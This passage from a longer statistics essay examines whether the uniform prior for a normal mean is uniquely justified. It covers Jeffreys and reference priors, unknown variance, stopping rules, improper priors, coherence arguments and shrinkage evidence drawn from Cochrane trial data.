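For a normal mean, I is constant and g₃ is zero, so the slope of the log prior is zero whatever A and B are. Even a rule with A = 17, which nobody could defend, gives the uniform prior, so the normal mean is a very poor test of a rule.

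*The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces* (Villa, 2026) weights each parameter value by what inference would lose if that value and a small neighbourhood around it were missing from the model. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the nearest remaining distribution, which is about ½I(θ)δ² for a neighbourhood of half-width δ. Villa states that the resulting prior is Jeffreys's, but the weight in the derivation is proportional to I(θ), not √I(θ). For a binomial proportion, that would give Beta(0, 0) instead of Beta(½, ½). For a normal mean, both weights are constant, so the discrepancy does not show.

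Jeffreys's rule, the reference prior and first-order matching, which provide most of the support for the uniform prior, are even more closely related. They give the same prior in every regular model with one parameter. (A regular model is, roughly, one with a smooth density in which the posterior becomes normal in large samples.) Each rule puts a uniform prior on the rescaled parameter for which the model is approximately a normal location model. These general results are modeled on the normal mean with known variance, so the three rules were almost certain to agree in that case.

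Counting derivations therefore exaggerates the evidence. In the conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo lists eleven works, published between 1947 and 1994, that justify Jeffreys's prior for one parameter from different viewpoints. Ghosh adds a family of derivations based on measures of distance between prior and posterior, indexed by a number β, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence at β = 0. Maximising the expected distance gives Jeffreys's prior for every β between −1 and 1. At β = −1, the chi-square divergence, it can give a different prior, and below −1 there is no maximum. Ghosh's family contains infinitely many criteria, but they all depend on the same normal approximation to the posterior.

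Some rules do not use the Fisher information. Kass and Wasserman describe one by the economist Arnold Zellner that makes the prior density proportional to exp(Z(θ)), where Z(θ) = ∫ p(x | θ) log p(x | θ) dx measures how concentrated the readings are. For a proportion, this gives p^p(1 − p)^(1−p), which differs from the earlier answers. For a normal mean, it gives a constant again, because moving a bell curve along the line doesn't change how concentrated it is.

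Zellner's rule agrees with the others because of the model's symmetry, not because of a shared formula. As the section on symmetry showed, a rule that takes only the model as input and respects shifts and changes of sign has to return the uniform prior. All eight rules in the table respect both when the analyst applies them to θ, so their agreement in the second column reflects a single fact about the normal location model.

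Without the mirror symmetry, the rules can give different priors even for location parameters. Ghosh finds that for a general location model the chi-square rule gives the prior exp(kθ), where k depends on the shape of the errors and is zero if they are symmetric. For example, if the lifetimes of lamps follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the logarithm of a lifetime has a location model with θ = log μ and skewed errors. Here I = 1 and g₃ = −1, so k = −½. Jeffreys's rule gives a uniform prior on θ, which is equivalent to 1/μ on μ, while the chi-square rule gives μ^(−3/2) on μ. If five lamps last 1,000 hours on average, the posterior mean of μ is 1,250 hours under the first prior and 1,111 under the second.

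### Unknown variance

The laboratory's balance had a known σ. Usually σ is also unknown, and then the rules disagree about the most familiar model in statistics.

With both parameters unknown, the Fisher information is a matrix, and Jeffreys's general rule takes the square root of its determinant. For one reading, the diagonal entries are 1/σ² for θ and 2/σ² for σ, and the others are zero, so the rule gives 1/σ². Treating the two parameters separately gives 1/σ. To compare the priors, let S² be the usual sample variance, with divisor n − 1. The likelihood is

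σ^(−n) exp(−[(n − 1)S² + n(θ − x̄)²]/(2σ²)).

Multiplying by σ^(−k) and integrating over σ leaves a posterior for θ proportional to

[(n − 1)S² + n(θ − x̄)²]^(−(n+k−1)/2).

This is a t distribution with n + k − 2 degrees of freedom. The prior 1/σ therefore gives n − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the standard t interval, and 1/σ² gives n.

The difference matters when n is small. With five readings and S = 10, the 95% interval for θ is x̄ ± 12.4 under 1/σ and x̄ ± 10.3 under 1/σ². The first interval covers θ in exactly 95% of samples, and the second in only 91.7%. With 25 readings, the second interval's coverage rises to about 94.5%.

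Jeffreys rejected his own general rule here, and Kass and Wasserman explain why. Suppose the laboratory estimates several means with a common σ from 30 readings in total. The general rule gives 30 degrees of freedom whether there is one mean or ten, so it makes no allowance for estimating the nine extra means. Ghosh gives a worse case, in which the laboratory weighs each of many objects twice. As the number of objects grows, the general rule's estimate of σ² approaches half the true value, while the reference prior's estimate approaches the true value. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), three of the leading advocates of objective priors, report in *Overall Objective Priors* that they know of no model with several parameters for which they would recommend Jeffreys's general rule.

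The symmetry argument also gives two answers. A change of origin and unit sends a reading x to a + bx, and these transformations form a group in which order matters. Adding 1 and then doubling gives 2x + 2, while doubling and then adding 1 gives 2x + 1. Because of this, there are two Haar measures. The left one, with density 1/σ², gives a set of parameter values the same weight after any change of origin and unit. The right one, with density 1/σ, is unchanged when the analyst relabels each bell curve by another of its features, such as its upper quartile θ + 0.67σ instead of its mean θ. For shifts alone, order doesn't matter and the two measures are the same.

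Kass and Wasserman point out that the argument about two analysts who use the same formal model generally leads to the left Haar measure. This is a problem for the argument because that measure gives the wrong degrees of freedom, and statisticians generally prefer the right Haar measure. Someone who relies on symmetry when the variance is known therefore needs a further reason to choose the right Haar measure when the variance is unknown. The usual reason is that its intervals have exact coverage, which is a different criterion from symmetry.

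The preferred prior changes again if the question concerns the ratio θ/σ, which measures the size of an effect relative to the scatter. According to Ghosh, the reference prior is then

π(θ, σ) ∝ σ^(−1)(θ² + 2σ²)^(−1/2).

For σ = 10, this density is about seven times as high at θ = 0 as at θ = 100. If σ were known, θ/σ would be a one-to-one function of θ, and the reference prior for θ would be uniform.

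Matching does not lead to this prior. Let t = x̄/S, and let W be the square root of a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom divided by n − 1. Under the prior 1/σ, the posterior for θ/σ is the distribution of tW − Z/√n, with Z standard normal. The posterior probability that θ/σ is at most φ is therefore

P(tW − Z/√n ≤ φ) = P((φ + Z/√n)/W ≥ t).

The right-hand side is the probability of a ratio x̄/S at least as large as the observed one when θ/σ equals φ. So one-sided limits from the prior 1/σ have exact coverage for θ/σ as well.

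Bernardo gives up the prior 1/σ because it leads to a marginalisation paradox. Under this prior, the posterior for θ/σ depends on the data only through t, and the distribution of t depends only on θ/σ. An analyst who saw only t should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior on θ/σ, but no such prior exists. Bernardo concludes that the original idea of one objective prior per model is untenable, and that statisticians can hope to agree only on one for each quantity of interest. So for θ/σ, the information criterion and exact matching give different priors, and there is a good argument for each.

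### When the readings decide when to stop

Objective priors can also change when the plan of the experiment changes. Suppose σ = 1 and the laboratory stops after one reading if it is above 2 or below −2, and otherwise continues to 100 readings. Let N be the number of readings it ends up taking. The decision to stop depends only on the readings, so it adds no factor involving θ to the likelihood. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is −N/σ², and averaging gives

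I(θ) = E(N | θ)/σ².

Jeffreys's prior is therefore proportional to √E(N | θ), where E(N | θ) = 1 + 99 × P(−2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | θ).

| True θ | Expected number of readings | Jeffreys density, relative to θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1 |

The prior density at θ = 0 is about nine times the density at θ = 5. The reference prior changes in the same way, because its construction repeats the whole experiment, including the stopping rule.

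Suppose one laboratory planned a single reading and got 2.5, while a second followed the stopping rule, got 2.5 and stopped. Both have the likelihood exp(−(θ − 2.5)²/2). Under Jeffreys's rule, the first has a uniform prior and a posterior mean of 2.5, while the second has a posterior mean of about 2.07.

This violates the likelihood principle, under which two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Subjectivists find the violation absurd. The second laboratory would have taken more readings if the first ones had come out differently, but they didn't, and an intention that was never acted on contains no information about the object's weight.

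In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) accepts violations of the likelihood principle, arguing that objectivity needs a frame of reference and that the natural frame is the statistical model. He adds that the violations tend to be extremely minor in practice. In the example the estimate moves by 0.43 standard errors, which is not minor, but the example was built to be extreme. Had the first reading been 1.5 and the laboratory gone on to 100 readings, the standard error would be 0.1 and the stopping rule would change the posterior mean by less than 0.01.

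Bernardo answers the subjectivists that an objective posterior addresses the "what if" question of what one could conclude if prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it. The prior that lets the data dominate may depend on the experiment, so a different experiment may need a different prior. This position is consistent, but it means that the uniform prior cannot be the unique objective description of ignorance about θ, because the same rule, applied to the same ignorance about the same object, gives a different prior in the second laboratory.

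Using the uniform prior in both laboratories satisfies the likelihood principle, but the posterior probabilities no longer match long-run frequencies. If θ = 0, the second laboratory stops after one reading with probability 0.0455, and the interval x ± 1.96 then always misses zero. Together with the misses after 100 readings, this reduces the coverage of the 95% interval to 90.7%. Jeffreys's prior raises it only to about 92%. An analyst therefore can't have both the likelihood principle and exact coverage here, although the uniform prior provides both when the number of readings is fixed.

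A stopping rule doesn't have this effect if it depends only on the differences between readings, such as how widely they scatter, because a shift of θ then doesn't affect the laboratory's decision to continue. The expected number of readings is the same for every θ, Jeffreys's rule still gives the uniform prior, and the coverage is still exactly 95%. The rule that stops at 2 causes trouble because it depends on where the readings lie on the line.

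### Rounded readings

Real balances also round their readings. If the display shows whole milligrams, shifting the object's weight by 0.3 mg does not shift every reading by 0.3 mg, so the model is unchanged only under shifts by a whole number of milligrams. In the running example, rounding is harmless because σ = 10 is much larger than the rounding step, which makes the Fisher information practically constant.

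With σ = 0.2 mg and the same display, Jeffreys's prior is not uniform. An object 3 mg heavier than the standard almost always produces the reading 3, so small changes in its weight barely affect the readings. An object 3.5 mg heavier produces 3 and 4 equally often, and a small change in its weight shifts the proportions noticeably. The Fisher information is 6.4 times higher at 3.5 mg than at 3 mg, so the prior density is about 2.5 times higher there. The prior peaks midway between whole milligrams, although nobody believes that objects are more likely to have those weights.

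*On the choice of a noninformative prior for Bayesian inference* (2012) studies the harder case in which the variance is also unknown. It finds that, for rounded data, the standard prior for a normal mean and variance is no longer appropriate once the scatter is about as large as the rounding step. The reference prior gives more reasonable results, but its posterior also has undesirable properties, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the problem. It concludes that a widely accepted prior would be hard to provide.

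### From agreement to a requirement of reason

People who cite the agreement often want to conclude from it that a rational person who knows nothing about θ must use the uniform prior. This argument needs four premises.

1. Having no information about θ is a definite state of mind, which a prior can describe.
2. Every reasonable formal rule gives the uniform prior for a normal mean with known variance.
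3. If every reasonable formal rule gives the same prior, that prior is a correct description of having no information.
4. For any state of information, reason permits only one prior.
5. Therefore reason requires anyone who has no information about θ to use the uniform prior.

Premise 2 is true of the rules in the table. It is false if "every reasonable formal rule" includes the one that maximises the information expected from the experiment the laboratory will perform, because that rule puts all the prior weight on a few points when the mean is restricted to a bounded range. A defender can exclude this rule by requiring reasonable rules to respect shifts and reflection. Premise 2 then becomes a theorem, but the requirement must itself be justified, and the number of rules that meet it adds no further support.

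Subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley reject premise 1. For them a prior records one person's beliefs, which need only be coherent, meaning that nobody could construct a set of bets on which the person is bound to lose. Kass and Wasserman write that a subjectivist has no pressing need for a way of expressing ignorance. Subjectivists also reject premise 4, since two people with the same evidence may have different coherent beliefs. Lindley had tried the other approach, and Bernardo describes his 1965 textbook as an explicit attempt to obtain the standard results of statistics from priors of Jeffreys's kind.

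Those who regard objective priors as conventions can reject premise 3 without disputing premise 1. Kass and Wasserman compare an objective prior to the default option in a computer package, which one uses when there is too little information to choose anything else. Berger and colleagues also offer objective priors as professional conventions. On both views, the uniform prior is an excellent convention because the rules agree on it, so nobody has to give up a favourite criterion to adopt it. But a good convention need not describe anybody's state of mind. Bernardo interprets probability as personal belief, yet he told Irony and Singpurwalla that he would not systematically bet according to the posteriors his own method produces.

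Berger's position is a little stronger. He distinguishes four views of objective Bayesian analysis: a completely coherent theory of learning from data, which he attributes to Jeffreys and Jaynes; the best way to communicate uncertainty in a specific, well-defined problem; a convention; and a collection of useful tools. He considers the first unattainable and the second often attainable. The normal mean with a fixed number of readings seems to fit the second view as well as any problem in statistics. But even if the uniform prior is the best way to communicate the result, that doesn't make it the only rational prior.

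A third group, the permissivists, accepts that evidence constrains opinion and that some priors are unreasonable, but denies that the evidence always leaves only one reasonable prior. They reject premise 4, but they also reject the subjectivists' view that any coherent prior will do. A permissivist could grant that the uniform prior is a reasonable response to knowing nothing about θ, and hold that N(0, 10000) is another. In the running example, the two priors give the same posterior to two decimal places, so it would be odd if only one of them were reasonable.

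Someone who agrees with Jaynes has a good reply that doesn't depend on how many rules agree. Suppose a person uses N(0, 4) for the weighing problem and is therefore 85.6% sure that θ is positive, when the uniform prior would make it 93.3%. If the person has a reason to centre the prior at 0 rather than 5, they have information about θ, and the argument for the uniform prior doesn't apply to them. If they have no reason, their prior treats 0 and 5 differently although the evidence doesn't distinguish them, and two people with the same evidence can disagree for no reason. On this view, the rules agree because they all respect the symmetry of the problem, and this shared cause doesn't weaken the case for the uniform prior, because the symmetry is what justifies it.

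The same reply covers the cases in which the rules give different priors. A laboratory that plans to stop at 2 has probably chosen that number because of something it expects, so the plan may itself be evidence about θ. Kass and Wasserman mention this argument. But if the stopping point was chosen by lot, it is no evidence about θ, and Jeffreys's prior still changes. A consistent follower of Jaynes should then keep the uniform prior, give up Jeffreys's rule, and admit that one of the agreeing rules depended on something other than the state of ignorance.

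The reply is strongest against someone with a sharply peaked prior and no reason for the peak. It is much weaker against the permissivist, because having no reason to prefer 0 to 5 is not the same as having a reason to weight them exactly equally. A person may have no definite opinion about how the two compare. The reply needs the assumption that a person without information must still have precise comparative opinions about every pair of intervals on the line, and that these opinions must stay the same under every shift. That is a substantial assumption about rational belief, and the agreement of the rules does not support it, because each rule returns a single prior by construction.

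## Can a prior with infinite total weight be a state of belief?

If reason requires the uniform prior, then a person must be able to hold it as a state of belief, even though its infinite total weight means it is not a probability distribution.

Bayes's theorem starts from a joint probability distribution of θ and x̄ and divides its density by the density of x̄. The uniform prior does not give such a distribution. With π(θ) = 1, the denominator equals 1 for every x̄, so the total weight over all values of x̄ is infinite too. Berger and colleagues write that the theorem "no longer applies" to an improper prior, and that the formula needs a separate justification even when it gives a proper posterior.

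Rescaling the prior doesn't turn it into an ordinary probability distribution. The interval from −100 to 100 is a fraction 100/L of the interval from −L to L, and this fraction goes to zero as L grows. In the limit, every bounded interval has probability zero. A laboratory that believed this would be certain, before the weighing, that the object differs from the standard by more than a tonne. This belief violates countable additivity, the rule in ordinary probability that the probability of an endless list of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities. The line is made up of an endless list of non-overlapping intervals of length 1, so if each had probability zero, the whole line would have probability zero instead of 1.

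### The limit defence

The usual defence treats the uniform prior as an approximation to a proper prior that is uniform on [−L, L]. The proper prior gives the posterior N(x̄, s²) truncated to [−L, L], which approaches N(x̄, s²) as L grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors is minus the logarithm of the share of N(x̄, s²) that lies inside [−L, L]. In the running example, with x̄ = 3 and s = 2, it is 0.17 for L = 5 and about 0.0002 for L = 10.

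Berger and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds for any positive, continuous prior that makes the denominator finite for all data. In a later handbook chapter, the same three authors call this a strong justification and conclude that one may use the formal posterior whenever it is proper. The condition excludes the uniform prior on the log odds of success, which has no proper posterior after a single trial. If that prior is cut off at ±L, the posterior mean of the log odds after one success is about L/2, so it depends on the arbitrary choice of L, however large L is.

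But this convergence is for fixed data. Someone who really held the prior on ±1000 would expect the sample average to fall anywhere in that range, not near 3. The defence compares the two posteriors at one average, but the cut-off prior puts nearly all its weight far from that average.

Fraser, Monette and Ng built a model in which this matters. Let θ be a positive whole number, and arrange these numbers in a tree where n has the children 2n and 2n + 1, and 1 counts as its own parent. The reading is equally likely to be the parent of θ or either of its children, so θ = 5 produces 2, 10 or 11. Given a reading x, θ must be the parent of x or one of its two children. A uniform prior on the positive whole numbers gives each of these a posterior probability of 1/3, so the two children of x together have posterior probability 2/3. But for any fixed θ, θ is a child of the reading only a third of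 the time, or never if θ = 1. The set containing the two children of x therefore has coverage of at most 1/3 at every θ, despite its posterior probability of 2/3.

This posterior is acceptable under the limit defence, because if the prior stops at m, the posterior for a fixed x equals the formal one exactly as soon as m reaches 2x + 1. But a reading above m/2 has no children within the range, so a person with the cut-off prior is certain that θ is its parent, while the formal posterior gives the parent a probability of only 1/3. This person expects half of all readings to be above m/2, whatever m is. The person's probability for "θ is a child of x" is therefore 2/3 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the correct 1/3.

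### Close on average

Berger and colleagues therefore call a prior permissible only if its posterior is always proper and, for some growing sequence of bounded ranges, the divergence of that posterior from the cut-off posterior goes to zero when averaged over the data that the cut-off prior predicts. The uniform prior fails this test on the tree. They give the limit of the average divergence as log 3, though a direct count gives half of that, about 0.55, because the lower half of the readings contributes nothing. The prior 1/θ passes, and its credible sets have the right coverage.

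For a normal mean, the cut-off posterior differs noticeably from N(x̄, s²) only if x̄ falls within a few standard errors of an end. Such values of x̄ become rare as L grows, and the average divergence is about 0.9s/L. With s = 2, that is 0.18 for L = 10 and 0.018 for L = 100. The uniform prior is permissible because this average goes to zero as L grows. Berger and colleagues prove the same for one reading from any location model whose error density falls to zero faster than 1/|t|^(1+ε) for some ε > 0. The result extends to any number of readings because more readings never increase the average divergence.

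In their exception, a reading exceeds θ by an amount t > e with density 1/(t(log t)²), so the error is above a million with probability 0.07. If θ is restricted to a bounded range of length 1 or more and the reading x is very large, the formal posterior puts only roughly 1/(x(log x)²) of its probability in that range. The divergence between the restricted and formal posteriors then grows like log x, and its average over such readings is infinite. The uniform prior is therefore not permissible here for a single reading, although it still has exact coverage. Exact coverage in a location model thus does not guarantee closeness to a proper prior. Berger and colleagues suspect that two readings are enough to remove the problem.

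For a normal mean, one can avoid averages. Kass and Wasserman report a theorem of Mukhopadhyay and Das Gupta (1995) that in a location model whose errors have a moment-generating function, some proper prior gives a posterior as close as one likes to the formal one for every possible reading. A normal prior doesn't do this, because it pulls the estimate further as x̄ moves away from the prior's center. The density proportional to exp(−0.01|θ|) keeps the posterior close for every reading, because the slope of its logarithm never exceeds 0.01 in size. With s = 2, it shifts the posterior by at most about 0.04 mg and changes no posterior probability by as much as 0.01. A person can certainly hold this prior, which has total probability 1 after rescaling and a typical |θ| of 100 mg.

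Hartigan's *Locally uniform prior distributions* (1996) shows under even weaker assumptions that, as the standard error shrinks, the posterior approaches N(x̄, s²) for any prior that is "locally uniform" near the true value and has suitably bounded tails. Even some discrete priors meet these conditions.

### Which is larger, the mean or the estimate?

A contradiction remains for anyone who takes the uniform prior literally. Fix θ and ask how often the sample mean exceeds it in size, so that |x̄| > |θ|. For positive θ, this happens if x̄ is above θ or below −θ, and by symmetry the general probability is

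P(|x̄| > |θ| given θ) = ½ + Φ(−2|θ|/s).

Now fix x̄. The posterior N(x̄, s²) has the same form with the two quantities exchanged, so

P(|θ| > |x̄| given x̄) = ½ + Φ(−2|x̄|/s).

Both probabilities are above one half, the first for every θ and the second for every x̄. If θ and x̄ had an ordinary joint distribution, averaging the first over θ would give |x̄| > |θ| a probability above one half, and averaging the second over x̄ would do the same for |θ| > |x̄|. This is impossible because the two events can't both occur, so their probabilities can't sum to more than one.

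Van Zwet (2018), in *A default prior for regression coefficients*, describes the same conflict in terms of averages, as part of a practical case against the uniform prior. If θ is 3 and s is 2, the average of |x̄| is 3.12, so |x̄| overestimates |θ| on average. If x̄ is 3, the posterior mean of |θ| under the uniform prior is also 3.12, so a Bayesian who uses this prior raises an estimate that is already too large on average.

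The proper prior exp(−0.01|θ|) avoids the contradiction by changing the posterior probabilities only slightly. When x̄ is well away from zero, its posterior probability that |θ| > |x̄| is 0.492, where the uniform prior gives 0.5. Near zero, the probability is well above one half, but the small deficit elsewhere extends over hundreds of milligrams and outweighs this excess. The overall probability is therefore 0.496, whichever variable one averages over first. Under the uniform prior, the probability is never below one half, so nothing offsets the excess near zero.

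### Betting against the posterior

De Finetti judged beliefs by the bets they commit a person to. Suppose that after each weighing the laboratory sells a ticket that pays 1 if |θ| < |x̄|. It sets the price at the posterior probability of that event, ½ − Φ(−2|x̄|/s), and a bettor buys one ticket every time. The price is always below one half, but the ticket pays more than half of the time whatever θ is, so the bettor always gains on average. The next table uses s = 2.

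| True θ (mg) | Probability that the ticket pays | Average gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.000004 |

The size bet's average gain is positive for every θ but approaches zero as θ grows. Whether this makes the laboratory's odds incoherent depends on the definition of incoherence. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, call posterior odds incoherent if a bettor can combine finitely many bets, with bounded stakes that may depend on the data, so that the average gain exceeds some fixed positive amount for every θ. The size bet doesn't meet this condition.

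Defending the uniform prior by coherence requires a limit on stakes, which is reasonable for real bettors but is still an extra assumption. Without the limit, a bettor could buy x̄ tickets that pay 1 if θ < x̄, at the posterior price of ½ each, and sell |x̄| tickets when x̄ is negative. The average gain would be s/√(2π), or 0.80, for every θ. No betting system can have a positive average gain for every θ when a normal prior sets the prices, because the gain averaged over that prior is zero.

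Mervyn Stone's criterion of strong inconsistency separates the same cases without using bets. A posterior is strongly inconsistent if, for some bounded function of θ and the data, the average at every fixed θ exceeds the posterior average given any sample by at least some fixed amount. Eaton and Freedman (2004) prove in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* that this happens exactly when a bettor has a sure average gain of the kind that Heath and Sudderth exclude. For the size ticket, the posterior averages are below one half and the averages at fixed θ are above it, but both come arbitrarily close to one half, so there is no fixed gap.

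Posterior probability and frequency do differ in the tree model, where the event "θ is not a child of x" has posterior probability 1/3 but happens at least two-thirds of the time. Stone's own example, as Kass and Wasserman describe it, uses a four-sided die marked a, b and their inverses. θ is the long string produced by many tosses, with neighbouring inverses cancelled, and one more toss turns it into x. For a given θ, the last toss cancels a symbol with probability 1/4, but a flat prior on strings gives cancellation posterior probability 3/4 for every x.

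Some priors for the normal mean are also incoherent. With the prior exp(0.1θ) and s = 2, the posterior is N(x̄ + 0.4, 4), so the laboratory would sell a ticket that pays 1 if θ < x̄ for 0.42. The ticket pays half of the time for every θ, so the bettor gains 0.08 per ticket on average. The same happens with every exponential prior with a ≠ 0, so coherence excludes them without the argument from reflection, but it does not exclude proper priors such as N(0, 4).

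These priors fail because, when they are cut off, much of their weight lies near the edge. If the tree is cut off at m, half of its numbers are in the outer half, where the edge affects the posterior. Strings crowd the edge even more, because each extra symbol triples their number. The prior exp(0.1θ) cut off at L has 63% of its weight within 10 mg of L. The uniform prior on the line avoids this problem because an interval has only two ends, and the regions near them become a negligible fraction of the interval as it grows. Heath and Sudderth's proof that the uniform prior's posterior is coherent uses the fact that shifting a long enough interval by any given distance moves almost none of it past the original ends.

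Objective priors can fail this test in standard problems. Eaton and Freedman show that a bettor can exploit the prior that Jeffreys recommended for the unknown covariance matrix of two or more normal variables. For the normal mean with known variance, *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) cites Lehmann's result that there is no set of samples on which the usual interval's coverage is below its stated level for every θ. So, unlike the buyer of size tickets, a bettor who chooses when to bet against the 95% interval at its stated odds can't gain at every θ.

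### Probability without countable additivity

De Finetti held that only finite additivity is a requirement of coherence: probabilities must add up for any finite number of non-overlapping events, and need not do so for endless lists. This removes the obstacle to a uniform state of belief. Define the probability of a set as the limit, as n grows, of its share of the interval from −n to n. The line has probability 1, the positive numbers have probability ½, and every bounded interval has probability zero. (For sets whose share never settles down, a more general kind of limit supplies a value.)

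Heath and Sudderth prove that posterior odds are coherent if and only if they come from some finitely additive prior. For the normal mean, a shift-invariant finitely additive prior has the posterior N(x̄, s²), which is also what Bayes's formula gives with the uniform density. So in this framework the formula gives a correct posterior, and the prior behind it is a finitely additive probability distribution.

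It also removes the size contradiction. For any ε > 0, the probability that |x̄| > |θ| exceeds 1/2 + ε only for θ in a bounded interval, which has probability zero. Its average over θ is therefore exactly one half. The posterior probability that |θ| > |x̄| also averages one half over x̄, so the two statements no longer conflict. However, a quantity can then be above one half in every case and still average one half, which is impossible under countable additivity.

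Another oddity is more serious. We can divide the line into intervals of length 1 and colour them alternately black and white, so that θ is in a black interval with probability ½. Each colour has infinitely many intervals, so we can sort them all into groups of two black and one white. Suppose somebody will tell the laboratory which group contains θ. The probability of black under the uniform prior's weights will then be 2/3, whichever group it is. The laboratory knows this in advance, yet its probability for black today is ½. With other groupings, the probability after learning the group would be 1/3. This is called nonconglomerability, and Kass and Wasserman point out that every probability that is finitely but not countably additive has it for some way of dividing up the possibilities. Heath and Sudderth's coherence rules it out only for the divisions by θ and by the data.

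The framework also weakens the claim that the prior is unique. The limit of uniform distributions on the interval from 0 to n is also invariant under shifts, but it makes θ certain to be positive, while the limit for the interval from −n to 0 makes θ certain to be negative. Heath and Sudderth remark that such invariant priors are often numerous and that any of them can be used, since they share a posterior. If the uniform density represents a person's beliefs before the weighing, it doesn't determine whether that person is sure that the object is heavier than the standard.

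Coherence in this sense also places very little restriction on what a statistician may conclude from the data a laboratory will see. Suppose a statistician announces N(x̄, s²) whenever x̄ is more than a tonne from zero, and otherwise declares that θ is certainly 17 mg. Bettors would ruin this statistician over any ordinary object. But if θ is many tonnes, the statistician almost never makes the foolish announcement, so no system of bounded bets has an average gain above a fixed positive amount for every θ, and the odds count as coherent. The theorem shows that N(x̄, s²) is permissible as a posterior, but it cannot show that N(3, 4) is the right posterior when the average is 3.

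A finitely additive uniform prior is thus a possible state of belief only in a weak sense. Its holder should accept a bet at any odds that the object on the balance differs from the standard by more than a tonne, and nobody who has put an object on a balance would do that. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* calls an unbounded prior "at best a convenient approximation to reality" and recommends checking its results as limits of what proper priors give. That check succeeds for a normal mean, but it justifies the beliefs of someone whose prior is proper and nearly flat over many standard errors around the data.

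## What does the uniform prior assume about the size of the mean?

A prior that is nearly flat over many standard errors around the data must be much wider than the standard error, so anyone who holds it expects the mean to be many standard errors from zero. The uniform prior is the limiting case of this assumption.

As the previous section showed, the uniform prior treats |θ| as almost certain to exceed any bound. It also gives each order of magnitude ten times the weight of the one below it. Sizes between 1 and 10 mg get a weight of 18, because they make up two intervals of length 9 (from −10 to −1 and from 1 to 10), and sizes between 10 and 100 mg get a weight of 180.

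This is consistent with the symmetry argument. Shift invariance means that the prior gives equal weight to intervals of equal length, such as 0 to 1 and 50 to 51. The region where |θ| is below 10 has finite length and the rest of the line has infinite length, so the same prior must give infinitely more weight to values of |θ| above 10.

The same happens with other functions of θ. Suppose θ is the log-odds of recovery in a group of patients, log(p/(1 − p)), and a study estimates it with roughly normal error. Recovery rates of 1% and 99% correspond to θ = −4.6 and θ = 4.6. An analyst who wants to be vague might choose the proper prior N(0, 10²). It gives probability 0.65 to recovery rates below 1% or above 99%, and only 0.17 to rates between 10% and 90%. N(0, 100²) gives the extreme rates 0.96, and the uniform prior is the limit as the standard deviation grows. Jeffreys's prior for a proportion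 gives the extreme rates 0.13, and a uniform prior on p gives them 0.02.

If θ is a log odds ratio comparing recovery in treated and untreated patients, the prior N(0, 10²) gives a probability of 0.82 that the treatment multiplies or divides the odds of recovery by more than ten, which hardly any treatment does. Bernardo warns that the naive use of flat priors as if they were noninformative "often hides important unwarranted assumptions".

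All of these priors lead to nearly the same posterior when the study is large, for example when the estimated log-odds is 0 with a standard error of 0.2. The assumption about size matters when the true effect is not many standard errors from zero, and whether that is common is an empirical question.

### Treatment effects in clinical trials

If the estimate is one standard error above zero, the uniform prior gives θ an 84% posterior probability of being positive, or odds of about 5 to 1. The posterior mean equals the estimate, so the prior never shrinks the estimate toward zero. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, Van Zwet and Gelman (2020) accept that every proposed criterion of objectivity selects the uniform prior for this model, but they call it "very informative both for the magnitude and the sign" of the effect.

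A prior can be informative about the sign of an effect even if it is symmetric. When an effect is small, the sign of its estimate is little more reliable than a coin toss, but when the effect is large, the sign is almost always correct. A prior that puts more weight on large effects therefore gives a higher probability that the estimate has the right sign.

We can use medical trials to check which expectation is right. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, took one main result from each of 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. For each trial they had the estimate and its standard error s, but not the true effect θ. They worked with the signal-to-noise ratio θ/s. The observed ratio, z = estimate/s, equals θ/s plus an independent standard normal error.

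This lets us recover the distribution of θ/s across the trials without knowing θ in any of them. They fitted the z-values with a mixture of four zero-centred normal distributions. The error adds exactly 1 to the variance of each component, so subtracting 1 from each variance gives the mixture for θ/s. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with 23,551 trials in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*. Their four components have shares of 32%, 31%, 30% and 7%, and the standard deviations of θ/s are 0.61, 1.42, 2.16 and 5.64. For the first component, the standard deviation of z is 1.17, and 1.17² − 1 is about 0.61².

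In the 2020 analysis, half of the trials have a true effect smaller than 0.84 standard errors, and only a tenth have one larger than 3.01. Under the uniform prior, effects this small would be vanishingly rare. A trial's power is the probability that its result reaches significance at the 5% level given its true effect. The median power is 13%, while researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%.

With the fitted distribution as the prior for a new trial, the posterior mean of θ is a weighted average of four shrunken estimates, one for each component. Component i multiplies the estimate by vᵢ/(1 + vᵢ), where vᵢ is the component's variance for θ/s. Its weight depends on how well it predicts the observed z. The next table gives the results from the 2023 mixture, with estimates in standard errors.

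| Estimate (z) | Posterior mean, uniform | Posterior mean, Cochrane | Sign correct, uniform | Sign correct, Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.841 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
| 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.21 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.39 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

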